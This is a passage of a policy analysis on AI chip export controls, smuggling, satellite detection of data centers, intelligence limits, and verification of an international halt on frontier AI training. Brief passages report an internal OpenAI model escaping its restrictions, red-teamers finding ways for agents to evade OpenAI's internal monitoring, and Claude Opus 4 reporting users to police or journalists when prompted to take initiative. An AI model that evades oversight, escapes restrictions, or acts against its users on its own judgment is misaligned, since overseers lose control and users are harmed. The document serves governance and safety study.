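The United States has repeatedly changed its rules on which chips China may buy. In April 2025 it began requiring licenses for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Chinese companies had already imported almost $18 billion worth. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips over the next three months. The US government relaxed the restriction in July, and China then limited H20 imports.

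In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200. A BIS rule in January allowed case-by-case licenses, which could permit sales of up to a million chips, according to the Institute for Progress study *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 but has more memory, so legal sales on that scale would exceed Epoch's median estimate of all chips smuggled through 2025. They would also be about two and a half times what the Chinese company Huawei could make in 2026, if an average of estimates quoted in *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* is right.

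Congress now wants to tighten export controls instead. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the defense bill would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. H200 sales could continue case by case.

Supporters of legal sales argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and make smuggling less profitable. Dependence would let Washington threaten to withhold future deliveries in a crisis, but China would keep the chips it already had, and Beijing's limits on the H20 suggest that it does not want to become dependent. Every large sale also adds to the chips that someone would have to find and monitor to enforce a halt. The reversals also give a foreign government reason to hope that it can bargain a restriction away or wait for it to end.

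### What the record implies for a halt

The controls have probably slowed China down. Epoch estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's, which would give China about 9 percent of the world's AI compute. Smuggled chips could cost buyers 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. China's own import limits and its difficulties in making chips have also slowed it down.

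A halt requires much more from export enforcement than slowing a rival does. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were about as much compute as the American developer xAI had at the time, and a single secret project with that much could break an agreement. The smuggled chips are divided among many owners, which makes them less dangerous than the same compute in one project. One vendor described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and combining such lots into a frontier training cluster would be slow and conspicuous. The Super Micro case is more worrying because it allegedly involved tens of thousands of chips and a single front company.

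Investigators have needed months or years to build cases, but an emergency halt may allow only days. BIS already has more leads than it can follow up, so it needs people who can visit a warehouse in Malaysia at short notice more than it needs additional intelligence. The government would also have to start tracking chips years before a halt, because nobody can reconstruct afterwards where hundreds of thousands of them went.

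Inspectors verifying a halt would face the same tricks. A government that had promised to shut down a data center could show them rows of idle decoy machines while the real ones ran elsewhere. Serial numbers alone would be weak evidence, so inspectors would need to test the chips.

The smuggling record understates the government's ability to halt a training run inside the United States. Smugglers succeed because a server is small, valuable and easy to relabel, and can pass through several countries. Most frontier training takes place in large, known data centers, so officials would know which building to visit, and a company could not move 100,000 working chips over a weekend unnoticed. The officials' difficulty would be legal rather than practical. Commerce did not need customs officers when it used export controls to take Anthropic's models offline in June.

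The Chinese government has little reason today to stop chips from entering the country, but an international halt could also change that. If China joined an agreement and meant to keep it, its police and customs officers would be looking for the same chips as BIS, and smuggling would become much harder. If it secretly meant to cheat, inspectors would face a state with far more resources than a few brokers.

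Chips that have evaded export controls matter most if an AI model is stolen or escapes, because even a small gray-market seller might have enough of them to run it. US agencies do not know where most of these chips are and could not ask their owners to switch them off.

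## Technical studies of what intelligence agencies can see

A large AI data center is much harder to hide than a shipment of chips, because it can use as much electricity as a small city and takes many months to build. US agencies keep their satellite images and intercepts secret, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what the agencies know about foreign AI. But civilian researchers have worked out how much anyone can learn from commercial images and public records, and the agencies can presumably do at least as well.

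### Finding a data center

Epoch AI, which produced the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling, also keeps a public database of AI data centers. According to its *Methodology*, analysts usually start with a news report, a company announcement or a social media post, then look for the site in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county for freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings because Amazon had built similar ones in Indiana.

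An AI data center can look like a warehouse from above, but it usually has rows of cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation. In the United States, public permits often give the number and power of the generators. Such permits are harder to find in many other countries, so analysts studying sites there depend more on overhead images.

A large data center's power supply is also hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) points out that even public satellite images show the transmission lines to aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which use about as much power as a large data center. But a government could put chips inside an old smelter, where the power lines would arouse no suspicion.

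Purchases leave records too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) notes that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' statements and documents could reveal a hidden site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is also traceable, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. However, knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is.

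Satellite images are also useful for checking companies' claims. In April 2025, Khazna announced that it had completed the steel structures of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study, found that the builders had not finished the foundations on April 3, and that the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. According to the study, ordinary images are better for following construction than for watching a finished site, and an analyst who doesn't know where to look may miss even a large data center.

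As of December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and more analysts than Epoch, but they are most interested in countries where public records are scarce.

### Huawei's Horinger site in numbers

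Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its computing capacity in four steps:

1. Estimate how much heat each cooling unit can remove, from its type and the number and size of its fans.
2. Multiply by the number of units, then divide by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies. This gives the IT power, which is the power available to the computing equipment.
3. Divide the IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. This gives the number of chips.
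4. Multiply by the speed of each chip and convert the result to H100-equivalents.

The cooling estimate can be very accurate. One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and Epoch's model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry usually assumes that every three gallons per minute removes 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies a capacity of 211.7 MW, within 1 percent of the model's figure.

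Epoch has been able to make such a direct check only twice. It expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. When Epoch mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, its model produced an unrealistic estimate of 1.5 gigawatts.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the method to a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia. The table shows how its estimates grew.

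| Date | Visible in satellite images | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Builders begin clearing land | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | Building 1 complete, with fans turning | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| March 2026 | Vapor above Building 1; a crane still over Building 4 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Fans turning at Building 4; cars parked outside | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Fans turning at Building 5 | 170 MW | 81,000 |

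Analysts can tell that a fan is turning because its blades leave colored smears in the image. Many satellite cameras record each color at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each color.

If the usual error applies, Horinger's IT power in August was probably between about 120 and 240 MW. The number of H100-equivalents is less certain because nobody can see the chips from above. Epoch AI assumes that they are Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, which gives about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch's *Google Omaha* lists 237 MW and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.2 kilowatts each. If Horinger used chips as efficient as Google's, the same 170 MW would support about 143,000 H100-equivalents rather than 81,000. Smuggled Nvidia chips could give a Chinese site considerably more computing power than it appears to have.

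Even a rough estimate is enough to answer some important questions. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Horinger has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Even if that figure were off by a factor of two, Horinger alone could not match the largest American sites.

### Small and hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how detection gets harder as a site shrinks. The table gives their findings for sites that nobody has deliberately hidden.

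| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Detection by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small | Mostly works |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Difficult |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | Practically impossible |

The 10 MW limit is based mainly on results from Joshua Clymer's program for finding data centers in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The sample is small, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find sites below 10 MW.

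How much a missed site matters depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs. Published proposals for international agreements would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At an assumed 40 percent of peak speed, a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would perform about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. It would reach the lowest limit in a day and a half and the highest in four years. As algorithms improve, dangerous models will need less computing, so smaller sites will become worth finding.

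A larger site could probably go undetected if a government tried to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is impossible to rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines the suggestion that data centers could be hidden on the seabed, and finds that power and cooling would be manageable but repairs would not. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected interruptions occurred about once every three hours. If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. Some repairs require a technician to unplug and clean parts by hand. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power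 cables, and they can be tracked by their transponders. Teague and colleagues consider an underground site or a disguised factory more likely.

A developer could also divide a training run among many ordinary-looking sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that better methods of distributed training will let sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each work together on a large run. They therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory onward to searching for secret data centers. Tracking would work well for new chips but would not locate those already smuggled.

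### What satellite images leave out

An agency that knew exactly how many chips a site had still would not know what they were computing, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers. Epoch often can't establish who uses a data center, because AI companies rent computing power under secret contracts. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without records of who the customers are. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone could reliably distinguish a forbidden training run from permitted work if a government were trying to disguise the run.

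Algorithmic advances are even harder to notice. If a research team finds a way to train the same model with half the computing power, its data center will look no different. A finished model that a company keeps for its own staff is also invisible from outside, even if it is far more capable than anything the company sells.

### People, messages and publications

To learn about algorithms and internal models, agencies need people who know about them, or access to those people's messages and documents. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests watching a rival's AI researchers for sudden changes in behavior and investigating companies that might be fronts. For example, an analyst might notice that several well-known specialists have left their jobs, stopped attending conferences and moved to the same remote city.

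*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends starting with the people and organizations most likely to do forbidden research. Agencies could search financial records for chip rentals and hiring, and interview researchers and people close to them. This approach can find projects too small for satellites to detect, but it works less well if the researchers are unknown or a government houses them at a closed site.

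Intercepted messages could reveal details that images cannot, such as the size of a model or when its training will end. But a careful project would keep its most important work off outside networks, and its managers might plant false messages for foreign spies to find.

Nuclear arms control provides a precedent, since national intelligence agencies have identified undeclared facilities for international inspectors to investigate. But nuclear projects leave physical evidence that inspectors can sample, whereas a developer can delete an AI model or move it to another country in minutes.

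Research papers are a cheaper source, and their absence can be informative too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. A lack of papers from an AI company is weaker evidence, because many companies keep their methods secret for commercial reasons.

### DeepSeek and the testing of released models

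DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials, but the company had described V3, the model it built R1 on, in a public technical report in December 2024. According to that report, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. At about a kilowatt per chip, the run would have drawn roughly 2 MW, well below the size that satellites reliably detect. An analyst could have learned more about the run from the report than from any satellite image. But the chip count was DeepSeek's own, and it did not cover the company's earlier experiments or its other chips.

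Once a company publishes a model's weights, officials can run the model on their own computers and test it. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, summarizes an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that CAISI published in September 2025. CAISI compared the models with leading American ones, using both public tests and its own. It found that DeepSeek's models were more expensive and more vulnerable to certain attacks than the American ones, and that they were inclined to promote the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. The cost finding was useful because much of the alarm about DeepSeek had been about how cheap its models were.

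CAISI has a stake in how American companies compare with Chinese ones, but outsiders can download DeepSeek's weights and repeat many of the tests. The larger limitation is that the tests cover only what DeepSeek chose to release, so they cannot show how many chips it owns or how good its next model is.

Egan and colleagues observe that cheaper, foreign or open-weight models reliably gain a new capability soon after a frontier model does. An agency that tests an unreleased American model may therefore learn what a Chinese company will be able to offer some months later.

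### Limits on watching American companies

NSPM-11's instruction to collect intelligence covers only foreign AI, and the agencies have much less legal freedom to investigate American companies. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence since 1981, treats most companies incorporated in the United States as "United States persons". Agencies may collect information about them only under procedures that the Attorney General approves, and the order almost entirely bars the CIA from electronic surveillance inside the country.

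The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires the government to get a court order before wiretapping someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. To get one, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and an American laboratory with a risky model is normally neither. The FBI can investigate suspected crimes, but training a dangerous model is not in itself a crime.

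These limits exist largely because Congress discovered in the 1970s that the CIA, NSA and FBI had spied on American political activists. Relaxing the limits for AI companies would help officials notice dangerous work, but it would also let a president read the private messages of companies that oppose the administration.

Anyone can still observe the outside of an American data center. According to FAS, xAI had sought permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. The company began removing the extra turbines after residents complained. Such photographs show nothing about the models inside the data center. American analysts may be able to intercept messages about a training run in China, but they usually have to rely on the company to learn about one in the United States.

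### What the companies share

Most of what the government knows about unreleased American models comes from their developers. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let CAISI's predecessor test their models before release. Both companies later reported that the testing had helped them find weaknesses in their defenses against jailbreaks.

Egan and colleagues found in 2025 that other companies were less open. Google and xAI did not mention any sharing with the government in the documents they published with their latest models. Both have since signed testing agreements with CAISI, but participation is still voluntary.

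Companies can also suffer for being candid. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model often tried to report serious misconduct by users to the police or journalists when testers encouraged it to take initiative. The company drew criticism, although later tests found similar behavior in its competitors' models. Lawyers reportedly advised one frontier developer not to help the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because the results could expose the developer to lawsuits or regulation.

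CAISI also needs specialists who can interpret what it receives. Its budget for fiscal year 2025 was $10 million to $20 million, while CNAS recommended $59.2 million a year. The highest salary in NIST's AI evaluation budget that year was $164,000, while OpenAI offered up to $370,000 plus shares for work on its evaluation team.

CAISI may not get to test a model that its developer never plans to release, and more money would not change that. The OpenAI model that escaped its restrictions in September 2026 was an internal research model, so officials could easily have known nothing about it beforehand.

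Incident reports can cover such models, but the clearest legal duty to file them comes from a 2025 California law, SB 53, which requires frontier developers to report critical incidents to the state's emergency services. California has little expertise in national security and no access to the intelligence that might explain an incident, so it would have to pass the report on quickly. The federal reporting system that the Super Intelligence Force is planning could shorten this process.

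Employees may be the first to notice a danger that their company has not reported. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claims. But American whistleblower protections mainly cover reports of illegal conduct, and a dangerous training run may be legal. In 2024, anonymous OpenAI employees told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's contracts required staff to notify it if they contacted regulators. OpenAI released former employees from these agreements after public criticism.

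Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect people who report an inadequate response to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. Congress had taken no further action by November 2025. Such a law would be particularly useful for internal models, because customers and outside testers cannot examine them.

Egan and colleagues also want the government to prepare a plan for mandatory information sharing and testing in case the voluntary system fails. The White House science office would write it with CAISI and other agencies, and consider whether to use section 705 of the Defense Production Act or another law. The government made 17 industrial assessments under that section between 2018 and 2024, so companies in other industries are used to such demands. Protection from liability could make companies more willing to share what they find.

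Having the plan ready would save time, but officials would still have to recognize that voluntary sharing had failed. A company that quietly stopped reporting its worst results might look the same as one that had nothing to report. The government would therefore need an independent source, such as whistleblowers or outside reviewers, to know when to use the plan.

Two reviews in 2026 indicate that outside reviewers can learn more when companies give them deeper access. OpenAI let two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spend three weeks testing the system that monitors its internal AI agents. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that the researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. OpenAI was also not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. That month, METR also reviewed Anthropic's assessment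 of the risks from misaligned models. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

Both companies gave the reviewers access voluntarily. Government evaluators with similar access could probably find such gaps too, but they would need the companies' consent or a new law to get it.

### The CIA's briefings to AI companies

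The Washington Post reported on December 8, 2026, that the CIA was giving leading American AI companies some top-secret intelligence and analysis on China's AI work to help them keep their lead. Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026) quotes the Post as calling this "a significant shift in practice". The Express Tribune's *CIA shares secret intelligence on China’s AI efforts with US tech firms* (2026) links the briefings to growing concern that China has used its intelligence capabilities to obtain American technology secrets.

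American agencies have long warned companies about threats such as foreign hackers, and they collect economic intelligence for government officials. But a long-standing policy forbids them from giving foreign trade secrets to American companies for a competitive advantage. President Obama included this principle in a 2014 directive on electronic spying. The policy let American officials distinguish their own espionage from China's theft of technology for Chinese companies, and it meant the agencies didn't have to choose which American companies to help.

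The Post wrote that the briefings "appear to break" with this policy. Whether they do depends on what the CIA tells the companies. Warning them that a Chinese laboratory has an unsafe model would be easier to defend than giving them details of how the laboratory trained it.

A company that learned from the briefings that its Chinese competitors were far behind might be more willing to pause, while one that learned they were close might speed up. Regular meetings could also help the CIA and the companies reach each other quickly in an emergency. But the briefings would give China another reason to refuse American inspectors, since it could expect anything they saw in a Chinese data center to reach its competitors in California.

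## Treaty designs, arms control precedents and US-China talks

A worldwide halt would require American agencies to check that other countries had stopped training dangerous models, and to let those countries check the United States. China is the most important of these countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. An agreement between the two would cover most frontier training at first, but other countries would have to join before they caught up.

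### What the agencies would have to prepare

Arms control takes a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed START I, the 1991 treaty that limited their long-range nuclear weapons. If an accident persuaded governments to halt AI, they would probably want an agreement within weeks, so the agencies would need to have done most of the preparation beforehand. The table lists the main tasks and the offices whose current work is closest to each.

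| Preparation | What it involves | Closest offices |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of chips | Finding out who owns AI chips, how many and where | BIS, the intelligence agencies |
| Verification tools | Devices and tests that show what chips are doing | Energy's laboratories, NSA, CAISI |
| Inspectors | People who can recognize a training run and work in a rival's data center | Energy, War |
| Negotiators | Diplomats and lawyers who understand the technology | State |
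| Secure channels | A line to a named counterpart who answers at night | State, White House |
| Plan for violations | Deciding what counts as proof, who judges it and what follows | National Security Council, Treasury, War |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, comes with a list of steps that governments could take now. They could start tracking chips, set up hotlines between Washington and Beijing, pay for trial verification projects and form an interagency group on chips that report their location. Another listed step, not building secret data centers, conflicts with Mazarr's advice to hide and disperse AI infrastructure.

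Much of this work would be useful even without a treaty. An inventory would help BIS catch smugglers, and a hotline would help after an accident. Inspectors are harder to justify before an agreement exists, because they would have little to inspect.

### Limits and registration in the MIRI draft

The draft would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Both countries would be initial members of its Executive Council and would have to agree to any new decision. A technical body would set standards and keep records, but member countries' own agencies would do much of the checking.

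The draft measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations:

| Activity | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | More than 10²³ | Banned |
| Training below these limits | More than 10²² | Needs approval |
| Smaller training runs | Up to 10²² | Free |

By 2025, some companies had already trained models with more computation than the highest limit would allow. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

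A developer seeking approval for a run would submit the code, the data and an estimate of the operations. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present in the building, would each have to approve the run in writing. The rule would apply even to a run with one three-hundredth of the operations used to train DeepSeek V3. Many American companies would therefore need a Chinese inspector's approval for fairly modest work, and they would object to this more than to almost anything else in the draft.

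The registration rules apply to any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each country would have to move such clusters into declared facilities and register the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction. Other articles extend monitoring to chip factories so that new chips are recorded from the start.

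The draft also bans research that would make general AI models more capable or much cheaper to train. MIRI's researchers dislike this ban but consider it necessary because the number of operations needed to train a model to a given capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. In the United States, a ban on publishing such research would face the First Amendment problems described in the legal analysis.

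### How long the largest unregistered cluster would need

The registration limit is supposed to make a banned training run too slow on unregistered chips. The following calculation uses the draft's own assumptions, 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization (the share of a chip's top speed that training achieves):

1. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many, 1,979 trillion, with 8-bit numbers.
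2. Sixteen chips can therefore perform about 3.17 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.
3. At 50 percent utilization, they perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶.
4. Dividing 10²⁴ by this speed gives 63 million seconds, or two years.

The result depends on the assumptions. The run would take two and a half years at 40 percent utilization, and four years with 16-bit numbers at 50 percent utilization.

The same cluster would reach the other two limits much sooner. It would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, the point at which a run requires approval, and 73 days to perform 10²³, the limit on further training of an older model. The draft is therefore much weaker at preventing further training of existing models than at preventing the training of new ones. Someone with a published model and an unregistered cluster of this size could break the rule, and inspectors would have to rely on sales records or informants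 to find out.

Better algorithms would weaken the protection further. If the computing power needed for training kept falling by two-thirds each year, keeping the same margin would require lowering the registration limit from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. This is the best argument for the research ban, but it is also a reason to doubt that the limits could last for decades if some research continued despite the ban.

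A cluster this small is also hard to find. Based on the server ratings in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), 16 H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, far too little for satellites to detect. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes that the 16-chip limit does not secure the training limit by itself, and recommends adding memory limits, chip tracking and whistleblowing.

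The registration schedule proposed in the draft's appendix starts with the largest clusters. The next table compares that schedule with how long a cluster of each size would take to perform 10²⁴ operations.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
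| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The schedule leaves very little margin, because a 16-chip cluster that started a banned run on the first day could finish at about the time inspectors were due to find it. The schedule is also hard to reconcile with the draft's main text, which gives countries only 120 days to register every covered cluster. Owners could probably report their chips by then, but finding those who had not reported would take much longer.

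### Checking a declared data center

Suppose China declares a data center with 20,000 H100-equivalents and says it only runs older models for customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper, divides the problem into four claims that inspectors would have to check: that the center has described its work accurately, that this work obeys the rules, that its chips do nothing else, and that China has no other large clusters. A government that wanted to cheat would do so on whichever claim was hardest to check.

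The operator first declares its chips and the models, data and code used on them, through a system designed to keep these details secret from the inspectors' own government. The declaration gives inspectors specific statements to test, but it isn't proof by itself.

Inspectors would then count the chips, test a sample and install cameras and seals that reveal tampering, so that nobody could remove equipment unnoticed between visits. They could start immediately, because this needs no new technology. They could also visit while a data center is under construction to look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. But they cannot tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is training a model or running one.

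Chip-level records could answer that question in four steps:

1. When a chip starts, a feature called secure boot allows it to load only approved system software.
2. The software records which code, model and data the chip uses.
3. The chip signs the record with its secret key, as it would in a location check.
4. Inspectors check the signature and compare the record with the declaration.

Some of the necessary features already exist in AI chips, but their security is doubtful. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. China and the United States would also worry about hidden functions in each other's chips. A serious hardware flaw might be impossible to repair after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that chips able to resist covert tampering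 by a government would take two to five years to develop, although weaker versions might be ready within months.

Inspectors can check the chips from outside instead of trusting them. They would rerun random pieces of the declared work on a separate computer that both countries had secured, and see whether the results matched. Meters would measure the data center's power use to show whether the declared work accounted for all of it.

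The difficulty is that inspectors would have to account for just over 98 percent of chip-hours to rule out even one banned run a month at this site. Its 20,000 chips provide 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could account for 95 percent of them, the remaining 720,000 would be enough, at the speed assumed above, for about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the draft's limit. RAND's researchers accept that such methods work best where a small amount of undeclared computing would not matter much.

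A simpler approach is to limit the network between chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas serving a chatbot only requires sending text to users. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could then serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. This would need only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. However, one group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations alone in about three months, and new training methods may need less communication.

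Staff can reveal violations that equipment monitoring misses. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with Gemini, so a large secret project would have to keep many people quiet. Inspectors could interview employees regularly and in person on a narrow set of questions, giving potential whistleblowers a chance to speak. MIRI's draft would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. Interview and whistleblower programs could begin quickly, but a government could evade them by choosing a small, loyal team and watching it closely. AI is also reducing the number of people such a project needs.

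Finally, each country's intelligence agencies would compare the declarations with what they knew from satellites, intercepted messages and human sources. This check does not depend on the other country's cooperation, and it is one of the few that could reveal a data center missing from the register. But an agency may be unable to show its evidence without exposing the source, and a third country has little reason to believe an American accusation without seeing the evidence.

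### Where the MIRI and RAND studies differ

The RAND paper and Scher and Thiergart's study for MIRI describe many of the same verification methods, and both conclude that the more technical ones need years of research. Scher and Thiergart emphasize that physical access can often replace missing technology, so governments could act soon if they were willing to let foreign inspectors in. The RAND paper emphasizes redundancy. It describes six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle check all four claims, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

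The layers are not fully independent, because whistleblower programs, interviews and often human intelligence all depend on someone on the project being willing to talk or unable to lie. The three technical layers need equipment that nobody has yet built and tested against a determined government. An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore rely mostly on inspectors, informants and spies.

The studies also differ in the scale of activity they address. RAND's methods are for activities that use thousands of chips for months. On the draft's assumptions, 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times MIRI's limit, so a country could pass RAND's checks and still exceed that limit.

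The underlying disagreement is about what verification is for. RAND's researchers think nobody can prevent training at a fixed level of computing power indefinitely, because chips and algorithms improve. They would use verification to understand the newest models before others could build similar ones, and to prepare defenses in that time. MIRI wants to hold the limit until alignment is solved, possibly for decades, so its draft also restricts research and chip design. RAND's aim is much easier to achieve, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks the newest models themselves could be fatal.

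### What arms control agencies did

Nuclear arms control shows that rivals can accept intrusive checks. The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet intermediate-range ground-launched missiles and let each country inspect sites where the other had built them for thirteen years. At some factories, inspectors watched the gates around the clock and could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to carry a missile. Under START I, the two countries carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years and shared almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights. In several treaties, they also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring.

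The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors the many countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. It watches more than 700 declared facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. National intelligence agencies have often given it leads. They provided satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, and intelligence that led the IAEA to demand a special inspection in North Korea. When the IAEA finds a violation, it reports to the UN Security Council and leaves enforcement to governments.

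An AI agreement could copy this division of work, with the CIA and NSA supplying leads, inspectors visiting the sites, and governments deciding what to do. RAND's researchers see little reason to give an international body its own spies, since national agencies have decades of practice.

Other features of nuclear inspections would also work poorly for AI. Models are easy to move or delete, and a data center can switch between permitted and banned work in minutes, whereas a missile factory takes months to convert. Inspectors of a training run might also see the secrets that make the model valuable. The computing power needed to train a model of a given capability also falls by two-thirds every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall at that rate.

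Governments owned the missiles they agreed to destroy under arms control treaties, but private companies own most AI chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention raised a similar problem, so Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply. An AI treaty would need such a law even more, because the government has no clear power to stop a domestic training run. Without that law, the United States might be unable to comply with the treaty.

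The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which were too hard to detect. An AI treaty could similarly start with data centers of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, which intelligence agencies can probably find, and add smaller ones as verification improves. The drawback is that a country could move its secret work to smaller sites in the meantime.

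### Responding to a violation

Under MIRI's draft, a country that suspects another of a violation would first complain. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council could then order a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 challenge inspections a year.

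But the council can order an inspection only if all its members agree, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modeled this article, lets any member request an inspection of any other.

If diplomacy and sanctions failed, the draft would let countries take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. A single country with credible evidence could decide to act, and the council would review the decision afterwards. The other countries would promise not to retaliate. Although the draft treats force as a last resort, a country would need China's consent to inspect a suspicious Chinese data center but not to attack it. A government whose request for an inspection had just failed might be tempted to attack, and China might well retaliate despite its promise.

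The draft mentions a less violent alternative, in which the United States and China install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's registered clusters. This would conflict with NSPM-11's rule against letting an adversary disable the national security agencies' AI. Either the agreement would have to exempt military data centers, which China would have trouble accepting, or the United States would have to change the policy.

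### A purpose and an ending

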